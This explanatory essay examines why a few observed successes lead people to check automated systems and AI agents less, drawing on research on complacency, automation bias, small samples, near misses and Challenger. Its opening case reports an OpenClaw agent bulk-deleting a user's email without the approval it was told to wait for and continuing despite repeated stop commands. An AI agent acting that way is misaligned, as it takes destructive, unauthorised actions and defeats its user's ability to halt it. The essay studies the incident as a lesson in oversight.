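# How a few observed successes lead people to withdraw supervision from automated systems

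## Supervision, and what it means to withdraw it

Supervision here means any human checking that could stop or correct an automated system, such as approving what it proposes, watching it run, or reviewing its results afterwards. People usually supervise a system when they first use it. After it has worked well a few times, they often check less, and they may do so long before they have seen enough successes to show that it fails rarely enough. Researchers described this in industrial plants and cockpits decades ago. It now also applies to partly self-driving cars and to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands and using other software.

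### The Yue inbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), was sorting old email with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their mail, calendar and other accounts. It had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, a small one for testing. Then she pointed it at her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) on his weblog, but the agent began deleting mail in bulk.

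Yue's explanation was that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model works from a context window, a limited store that holds the conversation and the data the agent has read. When the window fills up, the software condenses the older contents, and some detail is lost. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that Yue had given the rule about waiting only in the chat, so it was part of what the software condensed. The agent lost the rule but kept the task of clearing the inbox. The rule would have survived if it had been in the separate memory file that OpenClaw also keeps. The toy inbox had presumably never filled the window.

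Yue's screenshot, as Willison describes it, shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it a minute later not to do that, and ordering it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03, while it kept issuing delete commands. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes. Commenters later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but each of her messages had other words in it. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that she lost the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails. When someone on X asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose, Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and wrote that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had gone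 well on the toy inbox for weeks.

That is one person's account of her own reasoning, and it cannot show how common the pattern is. It is also an imperfect example of withdrawing supervision, because Yue widened the agent's access but repeated the approval rule for the real inbox. She said she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the same step as a move from a small pilot to a whole inbox, which was too large for the guardrail prompts she had used in the pilot. Weeks of success could not have exposed the approval rule's weakness, which was that it existed only as a sentence in the agent's context and nothing outside the agent enforced it.

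### Forms of supervision

On paper, Yue had chosen the strictest kind of supervision, in which the overseer approves each action before it happens. In a looser kind, the system acts while someone watches and steps in when something looks wrong. This works only if the person notices in time and can intervene, and Yue could not intervene from her phone. An overseer can also audit a sample of the finished work. Auditing takes much less time than watching, but it happens after the fact, so it suits mistakes that someone can undo. In the loosest arrangement, nobody checks the work at all.

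Engineers have long arranged such options on scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. For AI agents it adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Each level takes its name from the role left to the user:

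| Role of the user | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Operator | The user directs every action and the agent acts on command |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and carry out the work together |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| Approver | The agent asks only in specified risky situations |
| Observer | The agent has full autonomy and the user can only monitor |

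In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an agent whose user is an "approver" consults that user only when it has failed, reached a high-risk state, or met a condition the user set beforehand. It does everything else without the user seeing it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses a shorter scale. It starts with applications that need a user's confirmation before they can proceed, then covers those whose users can correct or override automatic decisions afterwards, and ends with what it calls "human-out-of-the-loop".

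Scales like these describe who has the power to stop what, but not whether the person uses that power. Feng and colleagues list this among their open questions, asking how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" when the user is an approver.

### Withdrawal by permission and by attention

Supervision can fall in two ways. One is by permission, when someone changes a setting or a rule. For example, a programmer turns on auto-approve, which lets an agent act without asking each time, or a manager decides that reviewers will read one file in ten instead of all of them. The change is a decision made at a specific time, and the person who made it can reverse it.

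People withdraw supervision by attention when they pay less attention but the arrangement stays the same. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives an example from industrial control rooms. A classic way to keep operators attentive to a steady process was to make them log its readings, but people, she observed, "can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A complete log therefore doesn't show that the operator was paying attention. This makes withdrawal by attention harder to discover and reverse, because colleagues and managers keep relying on a check that has mostly stopped, and the overseer may not have noticed the change either.

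People who stop reading approval requests may later stop requiring them. Someone who has been clicking "approve" for a week without reading may reasonably decide that the clicks are a waste of time and turn on auto-approve. This changes very little in practice, even though it is a large step in the settings menu, because they had already stopped checking.

Yue's step fits neither description exactly. She kept the rule, and nothing in her posts suggests that she had begun to read the agent's proposals carelessly. But she gave the agent far more to damage and left the check unchanged. This has a similar effect, because the same amount of supervision has to cover a larger risk.

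### Complacency, automation bias and trust

Checking an automated system less can be reasonable. A person who has stopped re-adding a spreadsheet's columns by hand is using it properly. Complacency means checking a system less than its actual failure rate and the stakes call for, so nobody can fairly call a person complacent without some idea of how often the system fails and how much harm a failure does. Tom's Hardware attributed Yue's mistake to "complacence". Her own word was "overconfident", which describes a state of mind. An overconfident person may still check as much as ever because the job requires it.

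Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation. Yue would have made one if OpenClaw had kept to the rule and shown her a list of mail to delete, and she had approved it without opening a letter she needed because the agent had listed it. She never approved anything, so what actually happened was not a commission error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the automation did not warn of it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground.

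Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, which suggests that an alignment director would be susceptible too. They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

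*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA-funded study, found that automation bias does not come from a general tendency toward complacency. The researchers gave some people an automated aid and others none, with the same events on the same tasks, and found that the omission errors, at least, depended on having the aid. This is compatible with the review, which is about what automation induces, because the study uses "complacency" to mean a slackness people would show with or without a machine. The study also found that the aid modestly improved performance on all the events where it did not err. People who rely on automation are often better off for it, which is part of why they keep doing so.

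Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that a machine or someone else will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. This attitude rests on beliefs about the system, such as "it has handled my mail correctly for weeks". It contributes to an intention to rely on the system, which the person acts on if circumstances allow. Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior", and that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Reliance also depends on workload and on a person's confidence in doing the job by hand. A reviewer with too much to do may approve an agent's changes with little checking even if they distrust the agent, and a pilot who fully trusts the autopilot may still scan the instruments because the procedure requires it. A survey of how much people trust a system is therefore weak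 evidence of how much they check it.

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. As an example of distrust, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and put the benefits at risk. They add that trust can vary in specificity, from trust in one function to trust in the whole system. Yue's error seems to have been more about how broadly she trusted the agent than how much. She had fair grounds to trust it with a small inbox, but she extended that trust to a job that differed in the one respect that turned out to matter.

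### Bainbridge's ironies

Even a conscientious overseer tends to become less able to step in as the system improves. Bainbridge explained why in a short 1983 paper, mainly about process plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for trouble and take control when needed. But manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people retain it by using it. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must suddenly take over from automation has no time to do this. The takeover also comes when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also wrote that an operator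 will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge argued from experience of plants and from other people's studies, and she did not test the whole chain in an experiment. Baxter and colleagues revisited her argument in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012), with case studies from three fields, and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The problem of context is visible even in Yue's few minutes with OpenClaw. The deletions were already under way when she sent her first message, asking what was going on.

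### What people do and what the evidence allows

It is easy to confuse how people respond to a system's early successes with what those successes justify. Experiments and records of use can show how quickly people become confident, how far their checking falls, and whether it recovers after a failure. Whether people are justified in checking less depends on how long the record is, whether it comes from the same conditions as the work ahead, how likely the overseer was to notice a failure, and how much harm a failure would do. Yoav Shoham, a cofounder of AI21 Labs, told Goldman that agents are fine for simple, low-stakes work with "high tolerance for error", and for such work a short record may be plenty. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether someone was right to stop checking, since a person can stop much too early and see no failure, or stop on good grounds and be unlucky.

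When failures are common, the two questions have nearly the same answer, because the owner of an agent that mangles something every other day soon finds out and keeps watching. When failures are rare, the answers can differ. A short run of tasks will probably be clean even if the system fails several times more often than its owner could accept, so the owner can't tell from a clean run whether the failure rate is acceptable. Yet each clean task adds to the owner's confidence, and each skipped check saves time immediately, while any harm from skipping it comes late or never. Sometimes the trial also leaves out the condition that causes the failure, as the toy inbox apparently did. More weeks of that trial would then have made Yue more confident without making the real inbox any safer.

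## How a short run of successes becomes confidence

If an agent fails at random on one task in 100, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is 0.99^n, or 95% for 5 tasks and 82% for 20. If a hundred people each try the agent on 20 tasks, about 82 of them will see no failures. With an agent that fails on one task in 1,000, about 98 of them would see none, so 20 successes barely help an owner tell which of the two agents they have.

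The other 18 people see at least one failure in 20 tasks, a rate of 5% or more, so the agent looks much worse to them than it is. These misjudgments cancel out across all hundred people, but each owner sees only their own tasks. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* gives a general rule that most samples of k tries will miss an event of probability p as long as k is smaller than log(0.5)/log(1 − p). If a system fails once in 20 tasks on average, most runs of up to 13 tasks have no failures. If it fails once in 100, the same is true of runs of up to 68.

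### The law of small numbers

An owner who remembered this arithmetic would put little weight on 20 tasks without a failure, but even people with statistical training tend to expect a small sample to resemble the population it was drawn from. *Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1971) described this tendency, using 84 professional psychologists' answers to a questionnaire about research decisions.

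In one question, the psychologists had to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had confirmed their theory with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23, where z measures how far a result lies from what chance alone would produce). They then had to estimate the probability that a second group of 10 people, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%, but the correct answer is closer to 50%. Even if the true effect is exactly as large as the first group suggested, z shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the expected value for 10 people is about 2.23/√2, or 1.58, which is just below the 1.64 needed for significance in this test.

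Tversky and Kahneman wrote that a believer in the "law of small numbers" has "undue confidence in early trends" (quoted in Effectiviology's *The Law of Small Numbers*). Such a person also rarely attributes a surprising result to chance, because he finds a cause for it. After an agent's first failure, its owner can likewise blame a badly worded request, reword it, and keep believing that the agent itself does not fail.

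### Decisions from experience

Researchers later ran experiments on how people choose when they have to learn the odds by trying things out. In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two options, with points they could exchange for money. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option. Clicking a button showed one random outcome, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real. Each student faced three of the six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each one.

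| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 (10%) | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing (20%) | 72% | 44% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
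| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

In the first two rows, the rare outcome is the bad one, and students who had sampled chose the gamble much more often than students who had read the odds. In the other four rows, the rare outcome is the good one, and sampling made students choose the gamble less often. In both cases, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome counted for less than its probability warranted. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except the choice between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3.

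The choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32 resembles an overseer's choice between the small, certain burden of checking and the rare, large harm from a missed failure. The gamble lost slightly more on average, but twice as many students chose it after sampling outcomes as after reading the odds.

The students clicked a median of only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per option. Someone who clicks seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. Averaged over the six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent clicks also seem to have counted for more. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices,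 while the first half predicted only 59%.

### Sampling error or biased weighting

These results could mean that the students responded sensibly to samples that happened to leave out the rare outcome, or that they saw it and gave it too little weight. An owner with a misleading sample only needs to learn the true failure rate to supervise the system properly, but an owner who underweights rare failures may neglect checks even after learning it.

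Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that sampling error explains almost all of the original results. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, people give rare outcomes too much weight. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data and found that most choices fitted the theory once they replaced the true odds with the frequencies each student had seen. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates followed the observed frequencies closely, with a median correlation of 0.97, so misremembering did not explain the choices. Prospect theory predicted 63% of the choices from these estimates and 40% from the true odds, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

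*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets. When people could decide how long to sample, they took a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of trials they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Wulff and colleagues concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience. When they looked only at trials in which the observed frequencies were close to the true ones, a gap still appeared in five of the six problems with enough such trials. Sampling error therefore seems to explain most of the gap, but not all of it.

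These experiments involved small sums, and people may sample more when more is at stake. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues list, participants with ten times the usual payment drew 33 samples instead of 11. But even with 33 samples, people would miss a one-in-100 failure 72% of the time.

Erev describes an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between losing 1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Both options lose 1 on average, so neither was a mistake. For the first few choices, participants got no feedback and took the gamble 49% of the time. After five rounds of seeing how the options turned out, they took it 65% of the time. They had known the odds from the start, so ignorance of the odds can't explain the change. A few mostly uneventful rounds pushed them toward the gamble, with an attitude Erev sums up as "it won't happen to me."

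His explanation is that people consult only the few past experiences that most resemble the present situation, even when they have many more. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) describes a rival view, from studies of individual decisions, that a short-sighted minority of people produces much of the effect.

Erev also reports that after a rare loss, people's tendency to avoid the option that caused it is weakest about three rounds later and strongest 11 to 16 rounds later. Overseers who behave like this may be least wary of a second failure quite soon after the first. But the pattern comes from people pressing buttons for small payoffs, and someone who has just lost a database will probably stay wary for longer than three tasks.

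The gap between reading and sampling also depends on the kind of choice. Wulff and colleagues found a gap of about 20 percentage points when one option was certain and the other risky. When both were risky, the gap nearly disappeared on one of their two measures. According to *Explaining Variation in the Description-Experience Gap*, the abstract of a September 2026 seminar at the Technion, the gap can even reverse. An overseer who chooses between a reliable check and no check has one certain option and one risky one, the case with the best evidence. If the check itself often misses failures, both options are risky, and these experiments are a weaker guide to what the overseer will do.

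### Near misses

A clean record can include tasks that went wrong but did no harm by luck. An agent might delete the wrong folder on a day when someone happened to have a copy. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define near misses as events in which chance played a role in averting failure. They argued that managers learn little from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. To test whether learning about near misses changes how people judge the same hazard, one of their experiments showed participants failure data and gave one group an additional paragraph about near misses.

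Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk a person feels from the risk that person would calculate. Someone can know that the odds have not changed and still feel safer because the last few near misses did no harm. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they showed that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur go on to underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, 2015). A person could also see the same event as a disaster that almost occurred and take it as a warning. According to AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace-safety professionals, people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring, and safety professionals are nearly alone in treating them as warnings before an accident has happened.

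### The Challenger reasoning

Organisations make the same mistake. In January 1986, a failed seal in a booster rocket caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, wrote in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The shuttle had flown 24 times before without such a loss. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss, so the successful flights could not settle which estimate was correct.

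On several flights, however, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the boosters. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the rings had held, and officials took this as a reason to fly again. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next." Officials also claimed "a safety factor of three", because erosion on one earlier flight had gone only a third of the way through the ring's radius, while in a test a ring had failed only after a cut one full radius deep. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through under its expected load, the design would have failed even though the bridge was still standing.

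Feynman found that NASA was also loosening its standards for the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, NASA certified the engines for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice that long without failure. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades in a fuel pump cracked, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which a crack had already appeared. It later argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that frequent inspections might make this safe, but he asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough.

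The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance". A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad follows, and the departure becomes the new standard. An owner who trusts a system after 20 clean tasks has not yet seen it fail. NASA's officials went further, because they saw the warnings and reclassified them as acceptable.

### When people turn against an algorithm

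Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between human forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students would do. Before choosing, some saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for 10 more students.

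The model forecast more accurately than the people in all five studies. But people who had seen it make forecasts were less likely to choose it. In most of the studies, this was true even of those who had watched it beat the human forecaster. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen neither forecaster and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model. Watching a human forecaster make larger errors did not consistently lower confidence in the human.

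The model in that study was off by about 23 percentiles on average, so anyone who watched it saw it miss almost at once. Most owners of an agent that fails once in 100 tasks won't see such an early failure. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a model that got every outcome right would win people over. Their participants who had seen no forecasts also had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70). Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, likewise found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. People seem to start out fairly trusting and lose confidence when they see errors. Of the hundred owners in the example, then, 82 may become too confident while some of the other 18 give up on a useful agent.

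People who see an automated system fail may not give up on it, though. Participants in the 2015 studies had to choose either the model or the human outright. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. People supervising an agent can usually correct it, so after an early failure they may keep using it but check it more.

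The size of the reaction also varies. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams, getting one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them $0.50. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. At the error rates they had seen, the tool's expected value would have fallen much more, from $0.45 to $0.25. The comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own prompts and may have doubted their skill at it. Every participant saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first one matters.

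Aversion also depends on the task and the person. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites evidence that it is stronger for subjective tasks, and *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites evidence that it is often stronger among experts. Experience with AI seems to make people harder to persuade, whether the AI is right or wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled people who had used AI before less often than people who had not (32.3% against 40.2%). When the AI was right and they were wrong, the experienced people also switched to its answer slightly less often (47.1% against 51.0%).

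In two studies, people ignored good AI advice more often than they followed bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of responses. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the help, and were misled by it in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a correct one more than 10% of the time.

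These teams had their own answer to compare with the AI's. Someone who hands an inbox to an agent usually does not know which messages the agent should keep until they open them, so they cannot doubt a particular decision without first doing much of the checking they hoped to avoid.

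## How fast checking falls in control-room and cockpit experiments

Experiments on confidence do not settle whether people check less. To measure checking, a researcher has to know when the system failed and what the overseer looked at, which is hard in a working plant or cockpit. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations, where the researcher decides when the automation fails and the computer records what the overseer does.

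### Steady and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a PC flight simulation. In the main version, people kept a moving target centred with a joystick, kept the fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automated system that monitored the gauges. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give the details in a report on 24 people, apparently from the first of the two experiments.

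Four gauges showed temperature and pressure. A pointer shifted from its normal position sixteen times in each ten-minute block. Usually the automation detected the shift, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the computer corrected the fault anyway, so someone who missed a failure had little sign that it had happened.

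For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the group, and 9 for the other half. For a second group, the reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

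The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the constant-reliability group caught significantly fewer of the automation's failures in each of the remaining 11 blocks. The group with varying reliability was catching more than 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the groups clearly differed after about 20 minutes. The researchers shut the automation off completely for the last 20 minutes of the experiment. The constant group then improved but still did not catch up, although both groups had been equally good at spotting malfunctions by hand during practice.

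Both groups worked for the same time, so tiredness can't explain the gap. The automation's average quality can't explain it either, because it caught 23 of 32 malfunctions in both conditions. Within the constant group, people whose automation caught 9 in 16 were no more watchful than people whose automation caught 14 in 16. Parasuraman and colleagues explained the result using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a view of a device when they first encounter it. That view becomes fixed if the device keeps behaving the same way, but not if its performance keeps changing.

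The experiment shows that poor checking can set in within half an hour, but it is weaker evidence that successes cause poor checking. No participant had a failure-free run. Even the better automation failed twice every ten minutes, and the worse one failed too often to be worth keeping. The constant group's automation had a steady record, which may have looked cleaner to them than it was.

### Competing tasks

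Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught failures very efficiently when they only had to supervise the gauges, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. The low detection rates came from people who were also steering and managing fuel.

The constant group steered and managed fuel no better than the group that watched the gauges more closely, so any attention they saved on the gauges brought no measurable gain on those tasks. This weakens the defense that the instructions told them to focus on steering and fuel.

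Another experiment in the 1992 report, also with 24 people, gives an idea of how much a busy person notices. One of the three tasks ran automatically in ten-minute blocks while the person did the other two by hand. The automation occasionally made small mistakes, such as letting the target drift. When asked afterwards, people reported 50% of these mistakes when the joystick task was automated, 40% for the gauges and 25% for the fuel. The researchers did not ask after every block, so that people would not start hunting for mistakes.

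Owners usually automate a job to free someone for other work. They therefore have the least reason to pay for the condition in which supervision worked well, with one person watching one system and doing nothing else.

### Very reliable systems

Automation that misses one malfunction in eight does not represent a modern autopilot well. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used levels of reliability they considered realistic. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested how well people could detect a single failure over three sessions.

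The results here are close to what we would expect if successes erode supervision. As the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it worse. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was worst on the displays that took the most mental effort to read. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that seems to report the same two studies, adds that people who said they trusted automation more and used it more often were worse at monitoring overall.

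A decline in checking over three sessions could come from boredom as much as from a growing record of success, because more experience with a system also means more hours of a dull task. People also tend to miss rare signals, whether or not a machine usually handles them. To separate these causes, an experiment has to vary how many successes people see and whether they have seen a failure, while keeping the task the same.

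### The Berlin life-support simulation

In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, of the Berlin Institute of Technology, published *Misuse of automation*, which reported an experiment with 88 engineering students. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same experiment at greater length, along with another on 56 students.

The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions in range. Occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke, and an alarm came on. An automated aid called AFIRA then displayed a diagnosis, and if the student confirmed it, AFIRA carried out the repair. If the diagnosis was wrong, the repair failed and the alarm stayed red. Meanwhile the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that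 appeared about twice a minute.

Students could check a diagnosis by clicking to open tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to tell whether AFIRA was right. This gave the researchers a standard for how much checking was enough. The psychologist Neville Moray had argued that anyone needs such a standard before calling an operator complacent. The log recorded which of the necessary readings a student had opened before confirming the diagnosis.

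All the students first learned to diagnose faults by hand and passed a test. They then had a brief practice with AFIRA, during which it made no mistakes. The researchers told them that AFIRA was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses.

The researchers expected each correct diagnosis to raise the students' trust a little and lead them to check less. If nothing bad followed, the students would check less still, a spiral that other researchers call "learned carelessness". A failure would have the opposite effect, and a stronger one. To test this, the researchers divided the students into four groups of 22. Two groups saw 5 correct diagnoses before a wrong one, and two saw 20. In each pair, one group had also seen AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

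| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both run lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Among students with no earlier failure, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made half as many of these commission errors as those who had seen 5. If successes steadily wore down supervision, they should have made more. The groups were small, though, and the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the 15 extra successes runs from a fall of 37 percentage points to a rise of 10. A longer run of successes might therefore still increase these errors somewhat, but there was no sign of that in this experiment.

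In the two groups with the longer run, students who had not seen a failure opened 92.0% of the necessary readings on average, significantly less than the 97.4% opened by students who had. But neither group's checking changed significantly over the four half-hour blocks.

Every student had heard that AFIRA could fail, but seeing it fail affected their checking much more. This resembles the gap between the people who read the odds of a gamble and the people who sampled it. The students who had not seen a failure may have already relaxed during practice, when AFIRA was always right, so the experiment may have begun too late to catch the decline in checking. Two hours may also be too short for checking to decline.

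### What people stop checking first

In the other experiment in the 2012 paper, checking did decline, but the decline appeared harmless. Three groups of 14 students used versions of AFIRA that automated different amounts of the job, and saw 18 correct diagnoses over two hours before a wrong one. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues regard this as learning to check efficiently, since the students saved effort without giving up anything they needed to judge the diagnosis.

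Students skipped more of the necessary checks when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. On these complex faults, the students whose AFIRA carried out the whole repair completed the fewest necessary steps. They mostly opened the right readings but skipped the interventions.

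More automation does not always have this effect. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same simulation, Lorenz and colleagues found that people checked more when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it. However, their aid always waited a fixed time for the veto, so confirming quickly saved no time, whereas students in the Berlin version could finish sooner by confirming sooner.

The results from the 56 students also support part of Bainbridge's argument about fading skill. In a final block without the aid, students who had carried out the repairs themselves were better at stabilising the oxygen level by hand than they had been at the beginning. Students whose AFIRA had carried out the repairs had not improved and may have got slightly worse, though their ability to diagnose faults had not declined.

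When AFIRA finally gave its wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it. In a fourth group, which had no aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 14 students who used the version of AFIRA later given to the 88 students, 5 went wrong after 18 successes. In the later experiment, 3 of 22 went wrong after 20 successes, perhaps because those students had an extra day to prepare. In the Berlin group's earlier studies, the share of people misled had ranged from 21% to 75%. Because the results vary this much between similar experiments, they are a poor guide to how often a given person in a real control room would be misled.

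### Trust and checking after a failure

The students' trust did follow AFIRA's record. They rated their trust on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Among students who first saw a long run of correct diagnoses, trust began fairly high, rose over the first three blocks, and fell below its starting level after AFIRA's wrong diagnosis. Among those who saw a failure at the start, trust fell sharply and was still down after five correct diagnoses. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from that one failure. A second failure lowered trust again, though by less than the first.

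Reichenbach and colleagues note that this agrees with Lee and Moray's 1992 study of people supervising an automated process, in which a single fault reduced trust considerably. The students who had seen an early failure then regained their trust, but they kept opening nearly all the necessary readings. Someone who measured only their trust would have thought the effect of the failure was fading.

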